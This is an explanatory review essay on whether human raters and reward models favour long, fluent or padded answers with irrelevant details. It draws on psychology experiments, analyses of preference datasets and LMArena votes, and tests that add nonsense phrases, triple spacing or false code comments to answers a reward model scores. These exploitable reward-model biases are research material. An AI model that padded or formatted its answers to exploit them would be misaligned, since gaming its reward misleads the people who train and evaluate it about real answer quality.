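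Thesaurus substitutions can change the meaning of a sentence or make it pompous, so this experiment can't show on its own that difficulty caused the effect. NonProfit PRO describes another of the studies, in which everyone read the same essay, half of them in Times Roman and half in an italic novelty font of the same nominal size. Readers of the novelty font thought the author less intelligent, even though participants readily said afterwards that the experimenter had chosen the font. This is surprising if the effect depends on readers mistaking the source of the difficulty. Perhaps they only thought about who had chosen the font once an interviewer asked.

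These studies measured opinions of an author's intelligence, not of the quality of an answer. Still, they show that length and fluency can affect ratings in opposite ways. Someone could lengthen the salt answer by writing that sodium chloride "effectuates a depression of the solidification temperature of the superficial aqueous film". A rater who goes by length should like this version better, while one who goes by ease of reading should like it less. Both should like the addition of the Titanic sentence, which is easy to read. A reward model that had learned only to score length would favour both additions, so it would disagree with human raters about the sodium chloride wording if they care more about ease.

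### Longer explanations from language models

The closest test with AI text is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). People estimated the probability that a language model's answer was correct, based on the explanation that came with it. The study used three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The selected questions were hard, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

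In the main experiment, groups of 60, 60 and 59 people judged answers from the three models, 40 questions each. In each answer, the model first said that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, the short ones had 24 to 34, and answers with no explanation had a median of 9. Each person saw a given question only once, but across people each question appeared about equally often in all nine combinations, so easy questions could not be concentrated in one of them.

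People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues report these comparisons as Bayes factors, which measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect. The results were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations affect confidence differently than if they do not. The Bayes factor for short explanations versus bare statements was above 100.

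Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that the two are equal. In a separate experiment, 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were right, and their explanations conveyed little of it.

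If confidence follows a bell curve, an AUC of 0.54 means that people were on average only about 0.14 standard deviations more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. If length raised confidence by more than that, people would, on average, trust a long wrong answer more than a short correct one.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations at a shallow level and relied on cues such as length. That may be too harsh, because the extra words mostly gave reasons for the answer, so they were not padding by the removal test. People also could not have known in advance that the reasons would be about as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones. The researchers also cite an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues that comes closer to testing padding, in which longer peer reviews of scientific papers seemed more persuasive and informative even when they contained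 no more information.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Its answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links, however, increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones.

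People did respond to the content of the explanations, though. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation at all. Although this result rests on only three explanations, it suggests that people read closely enough to notice a contradiction but lacked the knowledge to notice a false statement. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without explanations and did not vary length or polish separately, so their experiment supports the length heuristic only indirectly.

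### Paid raters' knowledge, effort and time

Knowledge of the topic seems to matter most. Length changed the opinions of Wood's students only when they knew little about the topic, and most participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had no specialist knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, these participants gave the model's answer as their own 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. With GPT-3.5, participants who rated their own expertise above 50% did not do clearly better than the rest (AUC of 0.600 versus 0.579).

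These participants resemble annotators more than Wood's students do, because they were adults working online for about $12 an hour, on one AI answer after another. An annotator with no legal training judging an answer about tax law is in much the same position, and a longer answer mainly gives them more statements they cannot check. A rater who remembers some chemistry should be fairly resistant to the effect of length on the salt question.

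Paid raters' involvement is harder to judge. They usually have no personal interest in the question, which in Petty and Cacioppo's theory makes them more likely to rely on cues, but they may lose work if their ratings are careless. Making them more accountable might weaken the length heuristic by discouraging shallow reading, but it might also strengthen the dilution effect. In Tetlock and Boettger's study, students who expected to explain their predictions looked harder for meaning in useless facts and diluted their judgments more.

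Petty and Cacioppo also list distraction among the things that stop people from weighing arguments. A tight deadline probably has a similar effect, though none of these experiments on length varied how much time people had. Raters who earn a fixed amount per comparison have a reason to hurry, and long answers take longer to check.

Other features of annotation should protect raters. Guidelines may warn them about rambling, and they may be allowed to look things up, whereas Steyvers and colleagues told people not to do so for the trivia questions. The effect of comparing two answers side by side is less predictable. Wood's students read only one version of the interview, and the people who judged AI answers saw one explanation per question. A rater who sees both versions will notice that one is longer, but can also check whether the extra words add anything.

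## Experiments on interesting but irrelevant details

A rater who compares the two salt answers may see that the Titanic sentence adds nothing and still enjoy it. Teachers count on that enjoyment when they put a joke or a strange fact into a dull lesson. For more than thirty years, psychologists have measured how these "seductive details" affect learning. They have paid less attention to whether readers prefer texts that contain them, which is what preference data would record.

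### What vivid details do to learning

In an early experiment by Garner and colleagues, people read a passage with or without seductive details and then listed the important information. *Inconsistent seduction* (Tislar and Steelman, 2021) reports that 93% of those who read the passage without the details listed all the main ideas, compared with 43% of those who read it with them. But the details also made the passage nearly 40% longer, so the second group may have done worse because they had more to remember.

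The best-known experiments are by Harp and Mayer, who in 1998 gave students a lesson on how lightning forms. Some students got only the explanation, while others also got vivid facts about lightning strikes. Those who read the vivid facts recalled fewer of the main ideas. They also thought of fewer solutions to problems that required them to apply the explanation, a skill that psychologists call transfer. (A transfer question about the salt answer might be why salting a road stops working on a very cold night.)

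Harp and Mayer tested three possible mechanisms for the harm done by vivid but irrelevant details. The details might distract readers from the explanation, break its coherence so that readers fail to connect one step to the next, or activate the wrong prior knowledge so that readers organise the whole text around the dangers of lightning instead of its causes. Highlighting the main ideas or stating the learning objectives should have helped if the problem was distraction, and signposting the structure should have helped if it was broken coherence. None of these reduced the harm. The details did more harm at the beginning of the passage than at the end. Harp and Mayer concluded that the details activate the wrong knowledge, since readers who meet the anecdotes first will interpret the rest of the passage in light of them.

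The design is clever, but the position result fits the other mechanisms too, because anecdotes at the end don't interrupt the explanation and readers reach them only after finishing it. Australian Catholic University's *Seductive details*, a summary for teachers, reports conflicting evidence from a 2020 meta-analysis by Sundararajan and Adesope, which found the largest harm, 0.70 standard deviations, when the details came at the end. However, the meta-analysis compared different studies with different materials, whereas Harp and Mayer moved the same details around, so their result is probably the better guide to position.

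Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel (2023), in *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt*, used instructions to try to separate the mechanisms. They told some of their 247 online participants that the details were irrelevant, and told others to process the details and the lesson separately, which should stop people from trying to fit the two together. They concluded that details can hamper learning without making the lesson less coherent.

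Length alone does not explain the effect either. In one experiment, people read about lightning or the life of a white dwarf star. Some read a plain version, some a version with seductive details, and some a version with boring details. Both kinds of detail reduced recall of the core content, but seductive details reduced it more. Readers of the seductive version also spent less time on the core text.

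### How large the harm is

In 2012, Rey pooled 39 studies of seductive details, which are interesting but irrelevant. According to Tislar and Steelman, he found that such details reduced recall by 0.30 standard deviations and transfer by 0.48. Details in text, the kind most relevant to chatbots, reduced recall by 0.27 and transfer by 0.65. Only 11 of the studies clearly supported the effect, while 13 had mixed results and 15 did not support it.

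A 2020 meta-analysis by Sundararajan and Adesope, covering 58 papers and 7,521 participants, found that interesting but irrelevant details lowered test scores by 0.33 standard deviations overall. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a meta-analysis presented at a conference in April 2026, found a drop of 0.16, based on 177 results from 50 studies. If test scores follow a bell curve, a reader of the plain text would outscore a reader of the text with the added details about 59% of the time on the 2020 estimate and 55% on the 2026 one. With no harm, the figure would be 50%.

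Some careful experiments find no consistent harm. Tislar and Steelman taught 132 undergraduates about plate tectonics, using interesting and uninteresting details matched for word count and reading level. The interesting details impaired recall only when the lesson began with learning objectives, the opposite of what the researchers expected. *Testing the seductive details effect*, a 2021 paper with two small experiments on school students, found that a longer set of seductive details in the text improved transfer. The experiments had about 30 students in each condition, so that result doesn't outweigh the meta-analyses, but it suggests that the effects of interesting but irrelevant details vary considerably.

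The known moderators give conflicting predictions for chatbot answers. Learning and the Brain, an education site, reports from the 2020 meta-analysis that the harm was considerable in lessons under five minutes but not statistically significant in those over ten, and that novices were harmed more than people who knew something about the topic. Chatbot answers are short, and people often ask because they know little. But the harm was smaller on screens than on paper, and smaller when learners controlled the pace. The Titanic sentence makes the salt answer 50% longer, but the whole answer takes about fifteen seconds to read and two sentences are easy to hold in mind, so the harm is probably slight. A long answer about a medical treatment, with an anecdote in every paragraph, is more like the lessons in these experiments.

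### A cost that readers may not notice

All of these effects are on test scores. A student who reads only the embellished lightning lesson can tell whether it was interesting but has no way of knowing that the plain one would have taught more.

In *The Paradox of Seduction by Irrelevant Details*, a field study that measured the same learners repeatedly, seductive details reduced negative feelings, which indirectly helped people learn. But the details also led people to review the material faster and spend less time on the task, which indirectly hurt their learning. If these learners were asked which version they preferred, the better mood would presumably count in favour of the details, and the time saved might too, despite its effect on learning.

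The same study gives a reason not to treat enjoyment as a mere error. In most experiments, participants keep reading because a researcher told them to, but chatbot users can stop at any point. Those who stop out of boredom learn nothing from the rest of the answer. A detail that keeps them reading might therefore pass the removal test even though it is irrelevant to the question.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

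Most experiments on approval come from a related line of research, in which people rate explanations of psychological findings. Weisberg and colleagues began it in 2008. One of the 18 findings they used was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation attributed this to people's trouble switching to another person's point of view, while the bad one was circular and only restated that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants read versions that also attributed the finding to brain circuitry in the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the explanation.

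Adding the neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class. It did not have this effect on 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it.

Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, pointed out several flaws in this design. Explanations with neuroscience were longer. The added neuroscience also interrupted the explanations and changed their grammar, which separated circular claims from the word "because", so readers may have missed the circularity. In their own experiments, the researchers put the irrelevant material in a separate sentence at the end and compared it with other irrelevant sentences of similar length. The table shows differences in average ratings on a seven-point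 scale from three experiments with 90 to 96 students each.

| Difference in rated quality | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation over circular one | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Neuroscience over no addition | 0.88 | 0.48 | – |
| Neuroscience over social science | – | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Neuroscience over other natural science | – | – | 0.33 |
| Brain image added to neuroscience | 0.05 | – | – |

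In the first experiment, an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised ratings by more than a real explanation did. Part of that effect may have arisen because some of the sentences hinted at a cause. The researchers removed such hints for the second experiment, and the effect was about half as large, but the participants were also different people. Adding irrelevant social science also made the text longer but raised ratings by only 0.18 over no addition, which was not statistically significant, so length explains at most a small part of the effect here. However, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found with 322 people that longer explanations were more satisfying.

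Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of good and circular explanations by about the same amount, so its effect was like the fixed bonus in the salt example rather than dilution. Students who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking were generally no less susceptible. In the second experiment, these students were better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but neuroscience raised their ratings about as much as it raised other students' ratings.

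Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suspect that people regard the brain as the best explanation for anything mental. Hopkins and colleagues later found a similar preference across several sciences for irrelevant information about smaller parts or more basic processes. If that is right, a rater might be more impressed by "Each water molecule contains ten electrons" than by the Titanic sentence, because the sentence about electrons sounds like part of an explanation.

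### Replications and a meta-analysis

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments, with 13,088 participants in total. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings by 0.25 standard deviations on average. They found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower. Results also varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations.

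Two of their comparisons are relevant to annotation. The effect was stronger when the same people judged material with and without neuroscience, which is closer to how raters work than judging one version alone. It was also stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they rated how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. In a summary for the journal's blog, Bennett and McLaughlin add that these effects do not objectively change people's understanding, even though people feel that they understand more.

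*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) also reports a preregistered online version of the test with 430 people, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. The paper's fitted model implies that, for people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma, the irrelevant sentence raised ratings about as much as a real explanation did. It raised ratings only slightly for people with a degree in natural sciences, and lowered them for those with a PhD in neuroscience or a related field.

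The same researchers had found a different result in their classroom. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Good explanations averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while circular ones scored close to zero either way. The sample was large, but it covered only one item, and people with comparable education in the online study responded to that item in much the same way. Across all 18 items, ratings varied about as much from one item to another as between good and circular explanations. Anyone who tests raters or reward models with only a few examples could therefore easily get the wrong answer.

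### When nobody tests what the reader understood

If raters reward answers that are interesting or make them feel that they understand, and nobody tests their understanding, their choices can favour details that leave readers worse off. Steyvers and colleagues found a different failure, in which longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. In the embellished lightning lesson, every sentence can be true, so a rater who checks each one will find nothing wrong.

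Even a small bonus could matter after training. If an irrelevant detail raises approval by 0.25 standard deviations, the average for neuroscience, raters might choose the embellished answer about 57% of the time. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, the odds of the ideal policy giving that answer rather than the plain one would then be about 17 times what they were before training. This is a rough illustration, because ratings of single explanations do not convert exactly into choices between two.

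The argument also combines two sets of experiments that used different kinds of detail. The details that impaired learning were mostly entertaining, such as anecdotes about lightning, while those that won approval looked like extra explanation. Few of the learning experiments asked readers which text they would choose, so the evidence that entertaining asides win approval is mostly indirect. The classroom results show that irrelevant material can also reduce approval.

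Nobody seems to have added seductive details to AI answers and measured both which version people choose and what they learn from each. The closest study is *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), in which 126 people used step-by-step plans from language models to answer 300 complicated questions. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons between plans and recorded 4,388 attempts to carry them out. Neither people's preferences nor those of reward models accurately predicted which plans helped. Differences in taste can't explain this, because people succeeded about as often with plans they disliked as with plans they preferred.

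The study is good evidence of a gap between how much people approve of AI answers and how useful those answers are, but it measured success at a task, not understanding, and did not add irrelevant details. Its users also tended to prefer shorter plans, although brevity did not predict success. People who are trying to complete a task may have little patience for interesting but irrelevant details.

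## What raters chose in existing preference datasets

Preference datasets record far more judgments than any psychology experiment, and most of those judgments compare real answers from language models. But nobody controlled how the two answers in a pair differed, so researchers have to work out afterwards which differences influenced the raters.

### Finding features without guessing them first

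In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to search seven preference datasets for features that raters might favor. Researchers who instead pick a feature themselves, such as politeness, and check whether raters prefer answers that have it will miss any preference they didn't think to check.

They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on these differences for each dataset. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a short list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Each autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were nonzero for a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.

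These features are only numbers, so GPT-5 read five pairs with high values of each feature and described the difference between the answers in words, such as "uses emojis". To check each description, a smaller version of GPT-5 marked which answer fitted it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers dropped any feature whose values did not correlate with these marks.

Finally, they estimated how each feature related to the raters' choices:

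P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

The last term holds length constant. The researchers report how much answer A's win rate changes between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B does. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, a change of 19 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time and loses 40.5%.

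How well these features predict raters' choices depends on the dataset. Their average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. On votes from LMArena, a public website where people compare anonymous chatbots, the features did almost as well as the reward model (0.700 against 0.716). On HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers, they did much worse (0.587 against 0.789), so the features don't describe most of what the reward model learned there.

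### Which answers won

The table gives some of the estimates. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment held conversations about values. The Reddit comparisons are between comments written by people, with upvotes treated as the choices.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
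| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| PRISM | Informative answer, not a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertain or evasive, not direct | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Generic closing question, such as "Anything else?" | +8 |
| Reddit | Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 |
| Reddit | Joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3 |

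Raters fairly consistently preferred direct answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were particular to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 random pairs from each. Flippant jokes in place of advice raised win rates on Reddit and LMArena but lowered them in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone with jokes, exclamations and emojis, but in PRISM that tone hurt answers the most of any feature compared.

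The short descriptions can be misleading. On Reddit, "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" gained 29 points, but another feature, described as detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations, lost 10. Both figures hold word count constant. The two features must differ in a way the descriptions don't capture, which is why the researchers recommend reading the underlying examples.

### Why the datasets disagree

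A dataset can only reveal a preference about something that differs between its answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, but PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, so the answers in a pair often differed in tone or in whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers that deliberately expressed diverse values, so its answers differed more in what they recommended. This is why sustainability became a factor in annotators' choices.

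The prompts and the raters' roles also differ. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is riskier than in a casual Reddit thread. LMArena's voters usually judge answers to their own questions, whereas Reddit comments get votes from passing readers who may only want to be amused.

These explanations are plausible, but the datasets differ in all three ways at once, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Raters also disagree within a dataset. Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred lists overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. This preference varied with age, gender and education.

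### Reversing a thousand votes

When one answer on LMArena refused a harmful request and the other complied, voters overwhelmingly picked the one that complied. To test whether a reward model learns this preference from its raters, Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of the pairs where this difference between the answers was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the altered data.

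The model trained on the original votes got 8.9% of the safety questions right in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models on which guessing would score 25%. Reversing 1,000 of those votes raised its score to 46.2%. Its accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change by more than the margin of error.

This is strong evidence that a limited set of choices can give a reward model a preference, and that changing those choices can remove it. But whether to refuse is a matter of substance, and the pairs were easy to identify. Padding would be harder to correct this way, because someone would have to separate long answers that won because of padding from those that deserved to win.

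### LMArena's style control

LMArena publishes a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by their votes. In August 2024 the research group that ran the site introduced an adjustment for style, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold)

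Each style term is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, (A − B) / (A + B), rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The length term depends only on relative length, so adding the Titanic sentence to the salt answer, which makes it 50% longer, changes the term as much as going from 400 words to 600.

The table shows LMArena's coefficients from 2024 and from April 2025, when *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) repeated the analysis with extra terms for emojis and tone. It also shows coefficients from a separate voting site, described in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In that study, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, conference visitors and the public voted, and the agents then used those votes for further training.

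| Style feature | LMArena, 2024 | LMArena, 2025 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means an answer one standard deviation longer on this relative scale wins 56% of the time against an otherwise equal one. For lists, the corresponding win rate is under 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists overlapped with the effect of length.

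The RSI Arena estimates are much less certain because they are based on only 795 and 1,096 votes. The first-round interval for length runs from −0.036 to 0.370, and bold appeared important at first but irrelevant about a week later. With so few votes, a regression cannot reliably separate the effects of features that usually occur together.

The 2025 analysis found that tone mattered a little. A very cheerful tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral one −0.026. The number of emojis made practically no difference. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the code public. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) from Arena, as LMArena is now called, records two later changes. In August 2025 the site stopped applying style control to its leaderboard for search tools, because style had different effects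 there. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. For these votes it added terms for a bias towards the answer on the left and for an advantage to models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat.

In LMArena votes, Movva and colleagues found an effect of 19 points for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type, while LMSYS found almost none. LMSYS gave each chatbot its own strength term, which separates the effect of formatting from the chatbot's overall strength. Movva and colleagues did not, so some of their 19 points probably reflects good chatbots that also format heavily. They also treated Markdown as one feature instead of three and excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

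### How strongly length predicts choice

The simplest measure is how often the longer answer wins, which was 72% of decisive votes in RSI Arena's first round. That is far more than the length coefficient implies, partly because the raw figure doesn't adjust for differences between the chatbots, and some poor chatbots gave very short answers.

The association between length and votes is weaker in Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 votes on 116 models, with terms for each model, formatting, length and language. One standard deviation of extra length went with 8.3% higher odds of winning, or a 52% chance instead of 50%. Bold type went with 11% higher odds and a more varied vocabulary with 17%. Formatting and the identity of the models predicted 63.5% of votes correctly, and adding length raised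 this only to 63.7%.

The French figure isn't directly comparable with LMArena's, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the absolute difference in length, not the relative one. It may also be too low, because their model includes the share of words in an answer that are unique. That share automatically falls as a text gets longer, so its estimated effect includes some of the effect of length.

Length alone may hardly matter in HH-RLHF. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on the dataset's choices and report that length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt each had weak effects alone but mattered more in combination. This evidence is indirect because it describes the trained models, not the raters. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, people who used step-by-step plans tended to prefer shorter ones. So humans have no general,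 fixed-size preference for length that every reward model could have inherited.

### Longer answers usually contain more

Even a strong correlation between length and preference would not show that raters reward padding, because longer answers may also contain more useful points. In RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the votes. Raters who ignored length and always chose the answer with more useful points would produce the same result if the longer answer had more of them in 72% of pairs.

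Longer answers tend to say more, which makes the effect of length hard to isolate. Hu and colleagues found that their measure of information in GPT-4's answers rose with word count. Between RSI Arena's two rounds, one chatbot's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and its rating, already adjusted for length and formatting, rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below. Either the longer answers were better for reasons other than their length, or the adjustment removed only part of the effect of length.

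Giving each chatbot a strength term accounts for differences in average quality, but the same chatbot may still write more when it has more to say. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Holding length constant can therefore remove real differences in quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues found that their adjustments moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured ability any better.

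Measuring quality separately should help. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does this with LMArena votes, including a score for accuracy alongside thirteen features of the answers and allowing tastes to vary between users and prompts. But two accurate answers can still differ in completeness, and the longer one will often be more complete.

The confounding can also hide a bias. If weak chatbots pad their answers more than strong ones do, raters' preference for padding could be offset by their dislike of the padded answers' poor content, leaving no correlation between padding and raters' choices. Raters who like extra detail but dislike rambling would also produce a small overall effect. A coefficient near zero, as HH-RLHF may have, therefore doesn't prove that its raters are unbiased. LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was only observational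 and said it planned randomised trials of length and formatting.

Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that any of their features affects people's choices. They add that a model can learn a feature whether or not the feature affects those choices, as might happen with length.

### Which of these preferences concern irrelevant content

Most of the strongest preferences concern substance, such as whether a response refuses, evades the question or answers it directly, rather than irrelevant content. The joke features don't test for a bias toward irrelevant content either, because they describe a joke that replaces advice, not one added to a complete answer.

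Preferences about lists and tone are mostly legitimate. One Community Alignment annotator chose a list of stops for a bicycle tour because it made the route easier to follow, so a paragraph would have been less useful to that person. Someone who finds lists choppy could reasonably prefer the paragraph. None of these regressions can distinguish helpful bold type from decoration, or useful extra words from padding.

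The clearest example of irrelevant content is the sustainability material in Community Alignment. For example, a beginner who asked for help building a website got advice about web hosts that use renewable energy. Annotators chose answers like this much less often than the alternatives. Movva and colleagues think this was because the material had no bearing on the questions. Political hostility is an unlikely reason, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The researchers warn that a reward model might learn to penalize sustainability content even when a user asks about it. The raters' dislike of these answers is only partly reassuring about off-topic asides, because the environmental advice often replaced the help people had asked for.

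Stock phrases had mixed results. In PRISM, answers that didn't mention being an AI gained 8 points, though such statements often come with a refusal to give an opinion, which raters also disliked. In HH-RLHF, answers with a generic closing question such as "Anything else?" gained 8 points, even though the question usually adds nothing to the answer. That fits the resemblance account of dilution, under which a courteous closing line can help. But these are correlations too, and an assistant may be more likely to offer further help when it has just answered well.

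## Tests that add irrelevant content to what reward models score

Padding tends to come with useful material, and researchers cannot separate the effects of the two using old votes. This is easier with reward models, because an experimenter can add the Titanic sentence to the salt answer, score the answer again and attribute any change to the sentence. Researchers have tried additions ranging from pure nonsense to padding that looks like a sincere attempt to help. The results depend heavily on the addition and the reward model.

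### Strings that mean nothing

Wu and colleagues started from RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They altered the texts in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, then checked how often each model still picked the better one. They tested ten models ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven score each answer separately, and three are generative models that read both answers and choose one.

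One alteration added five short phrases to the end of the prompt and of both answers. Each phrase was either "and true is true" or "and false is not true". Together, the five would make the salt answer at least two-thirds longer. Eight models became less accurate by one to seven percentage points, one stayed the same, and one became 13 points more accurate. Adding a random web address changed accuracy even less. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for these two additions and three others that apply only to Python code.

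| Addition | Best result of the ten models | Median | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web address | +5 | 0 | −2 |
| Vacuous phrases | +13 | −2.5 | −7 |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | +22 | −3 | −20 |
| The rival program, placed where it never runs | −17 | −48.5 | −78 |
| "# bad" on the better program, "# good" on the worse | −35 | −60 | −86 |

The same model produced all three gains. Its accuracy on the unaltered texts, about 70%, was the lowest of the ten models, and random typing errors raised it too. None of these changes gave the model any information about which answer was better. Perhaps some feature of the original texts had lowered its accuracy, and the additions hid that feature.

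The three generative models changed the least, by at most one point for the web address and the vacuous phrases. They process the two answers together, so they may ignore nonsense that appears in both, while a model that scores each answer alone can't compare them. Size could also explain the difference, since two of the three are very large. But the smallest lost only one point with the vacuous phrases, while a scoring model of the same size from the same developer lost seven.

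Accuracy changes only when a ranking reverses, so scores can change a lot without affecting it. Wu and colleagues report that some alterations hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically. This could matter in training, because a policy can add a rewarded string to one answer and leave it out of another.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that extra blank space can raise an answer's score. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. Putting three spaces between the words of answers to political questions raised the average score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which language model did the rewriting. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of that size gives the spaced-out answer a 73% to 78% chance of being preferred to the original. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as an LLM judge, preferred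 the spaced-out answer only 2% of the time.

The effect of triple spacing varied by topic. Of the 20 topics tested, it clearly raised scores in eleven and lowered them in seven. The effect ranged from +2.4 points for people seeking support for a conspiracy theory to −3.7 for workplace emails. For short explanations of scientific concepts, such as the salt answer, it was −2.3.

This bias probably doesn't come from raters. Wide gaps make a text harder to read, so processing fluency theory predicts that people would like it less. Preference data also presumably contain very few triple-spaced answers, so raters have little chance to teach a model about them. A more natural explanation is that the model can't reliably score text so unlike its training data, and its errors happen to raise scores on some topics and lower them on others.

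### Unused code and false labels

For questions that ask for a Python function, Wu and colleagues took the better and worse programs and pasted a copy of each underneath the other. A Python function stops when it reaches a return statement, and the original programs all ended with one, so the pasted code never runs and both answers behave exactly as they did before.

The models' accuracy fell by 17 to 78 points. But the pasted code was the rival answer, which is very different from neutral filler. The two altered answers contain the same two programs in opposite orders, so a model that averaged the quality of all the code would score them equally and be right half the time. Five of the ten models were fairly close to that, at 39% to 50%. Three models built on Llama 3.1 8B were right only 13% to 21% of the time, so they usually chose the answer whose good code never runs. They seem to have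 given more weight to the code at the end than to the code that runs. Only two models, both generative, did clearly better than chance.

Python also ignores comments, the notes that programmers leave after a "#". When the researchers wrote "# bad" after every line of the better program and "# good" after every line of the worse, eight of the ten models scored the worse program higher more than half the time. With "# bad" on both programs, the median loss was only 3 points. The models evidently used the comments as evidence of quality, so the first result reflects the effect of false labels more than distraction by irrelevant content.

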